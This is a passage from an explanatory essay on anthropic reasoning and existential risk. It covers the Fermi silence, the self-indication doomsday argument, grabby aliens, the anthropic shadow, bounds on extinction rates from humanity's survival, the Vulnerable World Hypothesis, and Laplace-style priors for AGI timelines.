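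Both calculations give the same average of 100. The average is misleading because a few combinations of high values produce as many as 51,200 civilisations, while half of all combinations produce fewer than about nine. In about a quarter of combinations, the expected number is below one. Similarly, if a village were equally likely to have 200 inhabitants or none, the average would be 100, but it would not be surprising to find the village deserted.

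The real uncertainties are much larger, with published estimates of N ranging over 11 powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined the published values for each factor. This gave an average of 53 million civilisations, but also a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

They then made their own estimates. The greatest uncertainty is how often life begins, because the time a random chemical search takes may grow exponentially with the size of the molecules it has to find. They centred their distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The average number of civilisations was still 27 million, yet the probability that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

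These figures do not yet take into account that we have seen nobody. How far they rise depends on which observation we use.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
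| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row carries the most weight but also requires the most assumptions about what other civilisations would do.

Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. When several factors could explain an observation, it mostly changes our estimate of whichever factor was most uncertain beforehand. In their model, the observations cut the median estimate for how often life arises by a factor of between seven and 10^37, but cut the median lifespan of civilisations by a factor of two at most. For example, suppose you assign a 40% probability to life being too rare for us to have neighbours, 1% to something stopping nearly every civilisation at our stage, and 59% to a crowded galaxy. If the silence rules out the crowded galaxy, the first probability rises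 to almost 98% and the second only to about 2.4%.

This weakens Hanson's warning, but it makes Bostrom's point about Mars more important. The conclusion depends on our uncertainty about the past steps. Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion could change if that uncertainty shrank to less than seven powers of ten. Finding that life had begun twice in one solar system would remove much of the uncertainty, and the silence would then need another explanation.

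### A doomsday argument from self-indication

The self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, was a way to escape the original doomsday argument. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* shows that applying the assumption to the Great Filter leads back to a similar conclusion.

She imagines three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development. Our civilisation is at the middle stage, and in every world only one planet reaches the last. If the filter comes before the first stage, only one planet reaches each stage. If it comes between the first and second, three planets reach the first stage and one reaches ours. If it is still ahead, three planets reach both the first stage and ours. The worlds start out equally likely. Self-indication weights them 3 to 5 to 7, counting each stage once for every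 planet that reaches it. Knowing that we are at the middle stage changes the weights to 1 to 1 to 3. The probability that the filter is ahead therefore rises from the initial one third to 60%. With a billion planets instead of three, a filter ahead would be almost certain.

Self-indication cancelled the original shift because we knew our birth rank. Here we know only what stage we have reached, and many more civilisations reach that stage if the filter comes later. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace 2010), a thesis on the same subject, applies three competing principles, of which at most one can be right. All three could raise the estimated risk of extinction, though the self-sampling assumption gave different results for some parameters.

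Self-indication poses a serious challenge to Sandberg and colleagues, because anyone who accepts it should heavily discount worlds with hardly any observers, which are the worlds that the very low rates of life in their model describe. But this would mean dismissing a hypothesis about chemistry without any chemical evidence, much as Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher dismisses a theory in physics without running an experiment.

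Even those who accept self-indication may not have to expect doom. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that we should also count simulated observers. A civilisation that passed the filter and spread across galaxies could simulate far more people at our stage than there are real people on planets that are about to fail. Self-indication would then favour the hypothesis that we are in one of those simulations, and that a civilisation did pass the filter.

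### Expanding civilisations we can't yet see

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, which is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. If intelligent life needs n hard steps, the chance of completing them within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so we would expect most civilisations to arise in the distant future around small, long-lived stars.

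Their explanation is that civilisations like ours have a deadline for appearing. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly changes the regions it controls, and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have appeared before then.

The model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, estimated from Earth's history as in the lock example. Earth's total window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years. The roughly 1.1 billion years remaining imply about 4 steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear imply about 12. The model uses six as a cautious middle value. The second parameter is how often grabby civilisations arise, estimated by treating our date as typical of the dates at which they begin. The third is how fast they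 expand, which is inferred to be very fast because otherwise we would probably see them.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time passes between its first light reaching us and its frontier arriving. For a civilisation that starts a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of space, that gap would be a billion years at half the speed of light but only about 110 million years at nine-tenths. At such high speeds, most observers who have not yet been overrun would see nothing, even though the frontier was on its way. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

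If this is right, the universe could contain other civilisations even though we see none, and the filter is slightly less severe than Hanson supposed in 1998. But the model is more discouraging about quiet civilisations, those that have not expanded. For even one other to have existed in our galaxy, a quiet civilisation's chance of becoming grabby would have to be below about one in 10,000, and for one to be active there now, below about one in ten million. We are quiet now, so our own chance of expanding would be just as low. This is why Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, regards a faint radio signal as a bad sign.

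Each parameter involves a disputable assumption. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the model implicitly uses the self-sampling assumption, and the report works through alternatives, including self-indication. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion would be visible. Machines might spread without capturing the light of whole stars, so not seeing a frontier would be weak evidence that nothing is spreading. The paper recommends searching for artefacts and fainter signs of technology.

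Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may not have been any hard steps. Complex life, for instance, could not have flourished until the atmosphere contained enough oxygen, so the delay before it appeared may reflect how long oxygen took to build up, not how unlikely complex life was to evolve. A step that appears to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first lineage to succeed may have shut out its competitors. Hanson noted in 1998 that a lack of oxygen seems to have delayed complex cells, but he still counted about seven to nine hard steps.

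If Mills and colleagues are right, humanity may not have arrived early, which would remove the puzzle the grabby model was meant to solve. Several steps in our past would also no longer be candidates for the filter, which by Hanson's reasoning is bad news because it makes a filter ahead of us more likely. However, planets that go through the right changes in the right order might be rare. The filter would then still be behind us, but it would be geological rather than biological.

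### How long technology lasts

A future filter would appear in the Drake equation mainly as a low value of L, the length of time technological societies last. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) argues that we cannot infer L from Earth's past, in which life has existed for about four billion years and detectable technology for only decades, or at most millennia. Our technology has only just begun, so its age is little evidence of when it will end. People might recover from a collapse, and humans are the first species on Earth that can deflect an asteroid. If we did die out, another species might develop technology later.

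We don't even know what fraction of Earth's past included technology. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that after millions of years the geological record would preserve signs of our impact on the planet, but not evidence that technology caused it. An earlier industrial species could therefore have existed without our knowing. They don't claim that one did, only that the tiny fraction of Earth's history we usually assign to technology is an assumption.

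The equation also uses the average lifespan of civilisations, which can be far longer than the typical one. If 99% of civilisations lasted a thousand years and 1% lasted a billion, the average would be about ten million years. Machines could also keep working, or at least remain detectable, long after their makers had died, so we might still find signs of technology even if nearly every species that built it had gone extinct. The longer technology tends to last, the fewer planets can have produced it without our noticing, and the more likely it is that the improbable step comes before civilisation begins.

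## What past survival says about the risk of catastrophe

Our technology is too young for its age to be much evidence of how long it will last, but our species is much older. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and in that time no asteroid, eruption or disease has wiped it out. As with the lift that ran for 100 days without breaking down, this record limits how high the risk can have been.

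### A limit from 200,000 years

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's past survival to calculate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. Our ancestors had to survive every natural hazard, known and unknown. Adding up separate estimates for each known hazard might have left out hazards that nobody has discovered.

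Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). To find the rate at which humanity's record would have had only a one-in-a-million chance, we solve

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.000001.

Taking logarithms gives 200,000μ = 13.8, so μ is about 0.000069, or 1 in 14,000 a year. For the rate that would have given the record a one-in-ten chance, 13.8 becomes 2.3 and μ is about 1 in 87,000 a year. Over a century, these rates give risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%.

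These are limits, whereas Laplace's rule for events that have never occurred would give a single estimate of about 1 in 200,000. The probability of any rate still depends on the prior. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the annual risk is 1 in 14,000 and otherwise thinks it is one in a million. Humanity's survival is about 800,000 times as likely if the risk is one in a million, so they should end up only about 0.01% sure that it is 1 in 14,000. Almost nobody would start out confident enough in the higher risk to still believe it after that update. Survival is less strong evidence against the weaker limit of 1 in 87,000. Someone who began 90% sure of that risk, with the same alternative, would still be about 52% sure of it.

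A constant rate fits the fossil record of many groups of species, but the argument doesn't depend on the rate being constant. If it varied, the same calculation gives an upper limit on its average over the period. That limit would be a poor guide to the present only if natural risks had become greater than the ones our ancestors faced.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the result against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species per year. Hominin species typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, at one every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but most are probably survivable.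 The largest in the past two million years was Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's record differs from one kept by an outsider because only survivors can consult their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence.

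In one example, a Toba-scale eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50 of the 500 that have one. People are therefore alive to study the past in 550 histories, and only 50 of those, or about 9%, contain an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times the share that survivors would find.

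If the chance of an eruption is P and the chance of surviving it is Q, the ratio between the two figures is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

For very rare events it approaches 1/Q, which is ten in this example, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. From this, Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, infers that if a disaster is certain to kill everyone, we can't use its absence from our past to estimate how likely it is.

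The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it gives survivors no reason to correct their estimates. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both know how often volcanoes have erupted on Earth and that no eruption has ended life there. Jill could have seen the Earth destroyed and Jack could not, but they have the same evidence about how often eruptions happen. Thomas argues that if Jill can use the record without correcting it, Jack can too.

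Imagine 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is 50% and another 1,000 where it is 5%. As before, observers survive one eruption in ten.

| History of the planet | Planets with a 50% chance | Planets with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 950 |
| Eruption, observers survive | 50 | 5 |
| Eruption, no observers left | 450 | 45 |

If you live on one of these planets and find no eruption in its past, the odds that it is dangerous are 500 to 950. An outside observer would reach the same odds, because 50% of dangerous planets and 95% of the other planets have a quiet history. If you do find an eruption, the odds are 50 to 5, again the same as for an outside observer.

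A survivor who finds no record of an eruption has two pieces of evidence that their planet is safe. The first is being alive, because safe planets have 955 survivors and dangerous ones have 550. The second is the quiet record, which is very weak evidence by itself, since 99.5% of survivors on safe planets and 91% of those on dangerous planets find no eruption. Together, they bring the odds that the planet is dangerous rather than safe back to 500 to 950. Thomas says that the earlier papers commit a form of base-rate neglect by leaving out the difference in the number of survivors.

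Our record of past survival is often compared to a catch from a fishing net. If the net's holes are six inches wide, catching only large fish doesn't show whether the pond also has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, the existence of anyone to look at the record is evidence about the risk.

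The shadow can still be defended if we change how the rates are assigned. The planets in the table have different rates, but suppose they all share one unknown rate. If there are enough planets, some will have survivors whatever the rate. If you then regard yourself as a random member only of the observers who live at our stage of history, your existence is no longer evidence of safety. The factor of 955 to 550 disappears, and a quiet record is almost no evidence of safety either.

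*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024) opened an online discussion of Thomas's paper, in which the writer Scott Alexander pointed out this possibility. Lukas Finnveden replied that such a narrow reference class probably would produce a shadow, but he doubted that the 2010 paper had argued for using such a class. He also worked through an example using the ordinary self-sampling assumption, with two planets and equal probabilities that the chance of catastrophe in each period is 50% or 10%. Survivors should then assign the 50% hypothesis a probability of 38.5%, compared with 35.7% if they reason as an outsider would. A participant posting as trammell attributed even this small difference to the doomsday argument, which self-sampling implies.

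Correcting for the anthropic shadow depends on a choice of reference class that is at least as open to dispute as the one behind the doomsday argument, so not everyone has to make the correction.

The limit of 1 in 14,000 hardly depends on who is right about the anthropic shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the shadow by supposing that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limit only loosens to about 1 in 12,000, however improbable the step is. Our long past is still evidence against a very high extinction rate, because the few species that passed the step under such a rate would have done so unusually early and would find themselves with a short past.

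The limit fails if the step takes a fixed time. Suppose humans could not have become scientists in less than 195,000 years. Only the last 5,000 years of the record would then count, and the limit would be about 1 in 360 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even a fixed timetable would make no difference, because the existence of science would still show that humanity survived that long, which is ordinary evidence of a low extinction rate.

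### Whether evolution shows that machine intelligence is feasible

The same selection effect can make a success look easier than it was. Hans Moravec and others have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that, as with the origin of life, observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. The existence of human brains shows that matter can be intelligent, but it doesn't show that a search like evolution's would usually produce intelligence.

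Shulman and Bostrom found that the strength of this objection depends on the rules for reasoning about oneself. The self-indication assumption removes it by favouring hypotheses on which intelligence evolves easily. The objection is stronger under self-sampling, and there they turned to evidence that our existence does not guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Octopus ancestors separated from ours before either line had a complex brain, and humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses became clever. Finding considerable intelligence in both lines suggests that the steps up to that level were not a fluke. But no other line on Earth has reached human intelligence, so this evidence cannot show that the later steps were easy.

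Human intelligence evolved, but we would observe that however unlikely it was, so it may tell us little about how hard intelligence is to produce. "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that this objection can be answered wholly or in part, depending on which rule for reasoning about observer selection is correct. Even so, evolution had an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years, so a search that was easy for evolution might still take too much computation to copy. Results from machines are free of this selection effect, and researchers have far more of them now than they did in 2012.

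### Using the date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that the selection effect could not distort. They were responding to fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. It might produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. It might also trigger vacuum decay, in which a region of space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

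For black holes and strangelets, we can check objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system still exist, as do many stars more than ten billion years old. We can't check for vacuum decay this way, because its effects would reach us at the same moment as any light that could warn us.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay struck each region once every billion years on average, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive the first 5 billion years as the first 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. If it struck once every ten billion years, the ratio would be only about 1.5, and a planet that formed as late as ours would not be unusual. The time observers take to evolve doesn't affect the comparison, because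 it reduces the survival chances of early and late planets by the same proportion.

An estimate based on an existing model of when habitable planets form puts the average interval between sterilising events at more than 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the interval is more than 1.1 billion years, which gives a rounded limit of one event per billion years.

That is less than one chance in ten million per century. But their conclusion that life is "highly unlikely" to be annihilated in the next billion years goes too far. If the true rate were at the limit, the chance of a disaster in that time would be about 60%. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that the true rate is well below the limit.

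Adrian Kent objects in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the method works only for disasters that could also have struck before the planet existed. This excludes disasters such as asteroid impacts, which need a planet to hit. If they come at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive its first five billion years, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The objection has little bearing on vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

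If Thomas is right, the method was unnecessary, because we could use our region's survival for 13.7 billion years instead. That gives a minimum interval of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence and about 2 billion at 99.9%. The results of the two approaches differ by only a factor of about two.

Tegmark and Bostrom then estimated the risk from accelerators. An earlier safety report suggested that natural collisions of the same kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so they divided one in a billion by 1,000 to get a maximum risk of one in a trillion a year. Kent replies that the factor is only ten under the report's most cautious assumptions. Physicists consider those assumptions unlikely, but nobody has given a good argument that the chance they are correct is small compared with one in a trillion.

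### When the argument itself may be wrong

Kent's last point applies to any very small estimate of risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

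Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a 0.1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 0.1% if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to your overall estimate, while the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

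A mistake could just as well mean that the report had overestimated the risk, an objection that Ord and colleagues considered. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. Allowing for mistakes hardly matters for ordinary risks, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

They also defend the 0.1% figure for flaws. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Careful work on extinction also contains slips. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that a rate of one eruption every 17,000 years exceeds their limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, when it is slightly below that limit. They also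 say that, with an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in 200 million, when it is closer to one in 500 million. These slips don't affect their conclusions, but others could.

Errors can also lie in the model or in the theory behind it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown.

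One safety analysis for the Brookhaven accelerator put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues point out that the accelerator had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for the selection effect. If Thomas is right, the mistake was in the correction, but in either case competent people published a faulty argument about the risk of catastrophe.

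The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40. No single argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, but Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings used several. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge and so would already have been detected in nature. Neutral ones, they argued, would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that we can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

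They still thought the collider needed further assessment. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of the collider killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure.

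The result depends heavily on the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and that number is usually a guess. In the original example, if this risk were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the total would be two in a billion, only twice the report's estimate. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster likely, since there may be other reasons to think it won't happen. Similarly, we can't prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but we needn't worry about it, because we know of no way it could and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

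Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure was one in a million, the weighted average would still be about one in ten million.

The formula also affects the limit on annual risk inferred from humanity's survival. Suppose there is a 1% chance that our record of survival is uninformative, perhaps because humans need a fixed time to develop science. The record would then favour an annual risk of one in a million over a risk of 1 in 14,000 by about 80 to 1, instead of 800,000 to 1. The weaker limit of 1 in 87,000 barely changes, because it was never very certain.

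### Risks without a long record

Past survival puts an upper limit only on risks that were present during the period survived. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so for the risk they pose, we can repeat the calculation with 81 years instead of 200,000.

| What humanity has survived | Years | Annual risk that gives the record a one-in-ten chance | Annual risk that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
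|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Natural hazards, counting from the oldest fossils attributed to *Homo sapiens* | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Natural hazards, on the cautious figure for *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 16% |
| A technology invented five years ago | 5 | 37% | 94% |

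The last two rows rule out almost none of the risk estimates that people actually hold. Surviving five years with a new technology is compatible with an annual extinction risk of 10%, and a technology that doesn't exist yet has no survival record. Even the nuclear figure is based on the assumption that the risk has been steady, although the weapons and the number of nuclear-armed countries have changed greatly.

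Some risks are partly natural. Modern travel could spread a disease that would once have remained local, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limit is still useful in these cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have raised the natural risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps more than 870-fold.

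The record is also evidence only about extinction. A permanent collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe too, but civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risks humanity creates are probably greater than natural risks, though they admit that the evidence for this is far more speculative. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, and we can't use humanity's long survival before 1945 to check them.

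## Modelling inventions as draws, trials and steps

To put a probability on the arrival or effects of a technology with no track record, people have to build a model and supply most of the numbers. Writers have compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, treated each year of research as a trial that may succeed, and broken a future event into a series of steps. The arithmetic is easy in each case, but people disagree about the numbers and about whether technology works the way the model assumes.

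### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but if it did, it would have no way to undo the invention.

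Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal either. A few people in every large population would want to use such a weapon, so many cities would probably have been destroyed.

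Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He uses that phrase for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many of them would act out of self-interest, and a few would be willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

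He defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold far short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic changes to the world order. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatened humanity's survival. It also does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

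If nuclear weapons were easy to make, too many people would have the power to cause great destruction. Bostrom describes three other ways a technology could devastate civilisation. In a "safe first strike", a few powerful states can gain by attacking first. This might have happened in the Cold War if submarines carrying nuclear missiles had been easy to track, because neither side could have counted on being able to retaliate. In "worse global warming", many people each gain by doing a little damage, as they would if burning fossil fuels were set to warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. In "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk that leads to an accident. Even careful and well-coordinated people would take that risk because they believed the benefits outweighed the dangers.

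The best response depends on where the danger comes from. Making a few governments more peaceful could do a lot to prevent a first strike, but it would hardly help against a weapon that anyone could make at home. Bostrom suggests that even halving the number of people who would use such a weapon might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. We don't know how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving their number lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of a range of six powers of ten, or 10% of a range of three.

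### Counting the draws

Bostrom doesn't estimate how common black balls are. If each new technology had a 0.1% chance of being one, the chance of at least one black ball in 1,000 draws would be about 63%. The calculation is the same as for a hazard rate.

We can estimate the rate from the technologies we already have, but the estimate depends on what we assumed beforehand. Suppose that 1,000 inventions have been safe, and that we began by considering every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely. The chance that the next 1,000 are also safe is then 1,001/2,001, so there is about a 50% chance of a black ball among them. This matches Gott's rule, which gives anything an even chance of doubling its present age, and it has a similar weakness. Treating all rates as equally likely means giving the first invention an even chance of destroying civilisation. Someone who instead gave the first invention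 a 1 in 10,000 chance, and then learned from the safe ones by the method described below, would put the risk from the next 1,000 at about 8%.

The safe record is also weak evidence that the urn contains no black balls. If 0.1% of inventions were black balls, we would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 inventions unharmed, so a safe record of that length is less than three times as likely with no black balls as with that rate. This supports Bostrom's view that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. It doesn't support his remark that we have "just been lucky" so far, because we needed luck only if there were black balls to draw. Bostrom himself says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

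It is also unclear what counts as one draw, since a smartphone could be one invention or several hundred. This makes little difference to the 50% calculation, because dividing inventions more finely increases the number of past and future draws in the same proportion. But it matters a great deal for anyone who assumes a fixed rate, because 0.1% per smartphone is a very different claim from 0.1% per component.

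The 63% figure also depends on the draws being independent. Bostrom admits that it would be more realistic to imagine some of the balls joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one brings others with it. Suppose the 1,000 technologies come in 100 groups of ten, and all the technologies in a group have the same colour. If each group has a 0.1% chance of being black, the expected number of black balls is still one, but the chance of drawing any falls from 63% to about 10%, because black balls now come ten at a time.

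He also gives the balls different textures, which provide clues to their colours. Without such clues, nobody could follow his advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that we can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes this passage but points out that von Neumann did seem to think a separation could last several years. If AI is about to transform society, a delay of that length could be valuable.

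Bostrom also imagines many researchers drawing from the urn instead of one person, and compares them to prospectors looking for "gold and glory, and citations". Having more researchers makes restraint harder. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of pursuing a line of research that others avoid as too dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pursue it.

A black ball might not remain dangerous forever. We can't un-invent a weapon, but Bostrom says a vulnerability can close if someone develops an affordable defence. The total risk then depends on how long the world is exposed, which may depend on how rich it is. Clancy describes an economic model in which wealthier societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can reduce the total risk even while raising the risk in each year. For example, an annual risk of 1% for 50 years gives a total risk of 39%, while 1.5%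 for 25 years gives 31%. An urn with a fixed proportion of black balls leaves out this possibility.

The most controversial part of the paper is its remedy. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect civilisation against black balls in general. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which software monitors for signs of a planned attack. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the hypothesis, reads him as arguing for enlarged state capacity. His conclusion is more cautious. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for such measures, and he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. Hanson has objected that a stronger global government could become a single point of failure. Bostrom shares some of this concern and warns that a surveillance system could make totalitarianism easier.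 He also counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, so a system built to guard against black balls could itself be a black ball.

### Years of research as trials

The calculation with 1,000 safe inventions is an application of Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. If an event has failed to happen in all of n trials, the rule gives it a chance of

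1 / (n + 2)

on the next one. It is as if we had also seen two imaginary trials, one of which was a success.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) adapted this rule to estimate when AGI will arrive. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and who learns each year only how much effort researchers have put in and whether they have succeeded. He then asked what this person should believe about the future.

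After 64 years of failure to build AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson considered this far too high. The rule implies that in 1956 researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The 91% figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

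He therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a **first-trial probability**, chosen to reflect how difficult the project looked before anyone began. If this is 1/N, and we otherwise follow Laplace, the chance of success at some point in the next m trials after n failures is

m / (N − 1 + n + m).

In 2021, 65 years had passed since the Dartmouth meeting. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within the next 15 years was

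15 / (299 + 65 + 15) = 4%.

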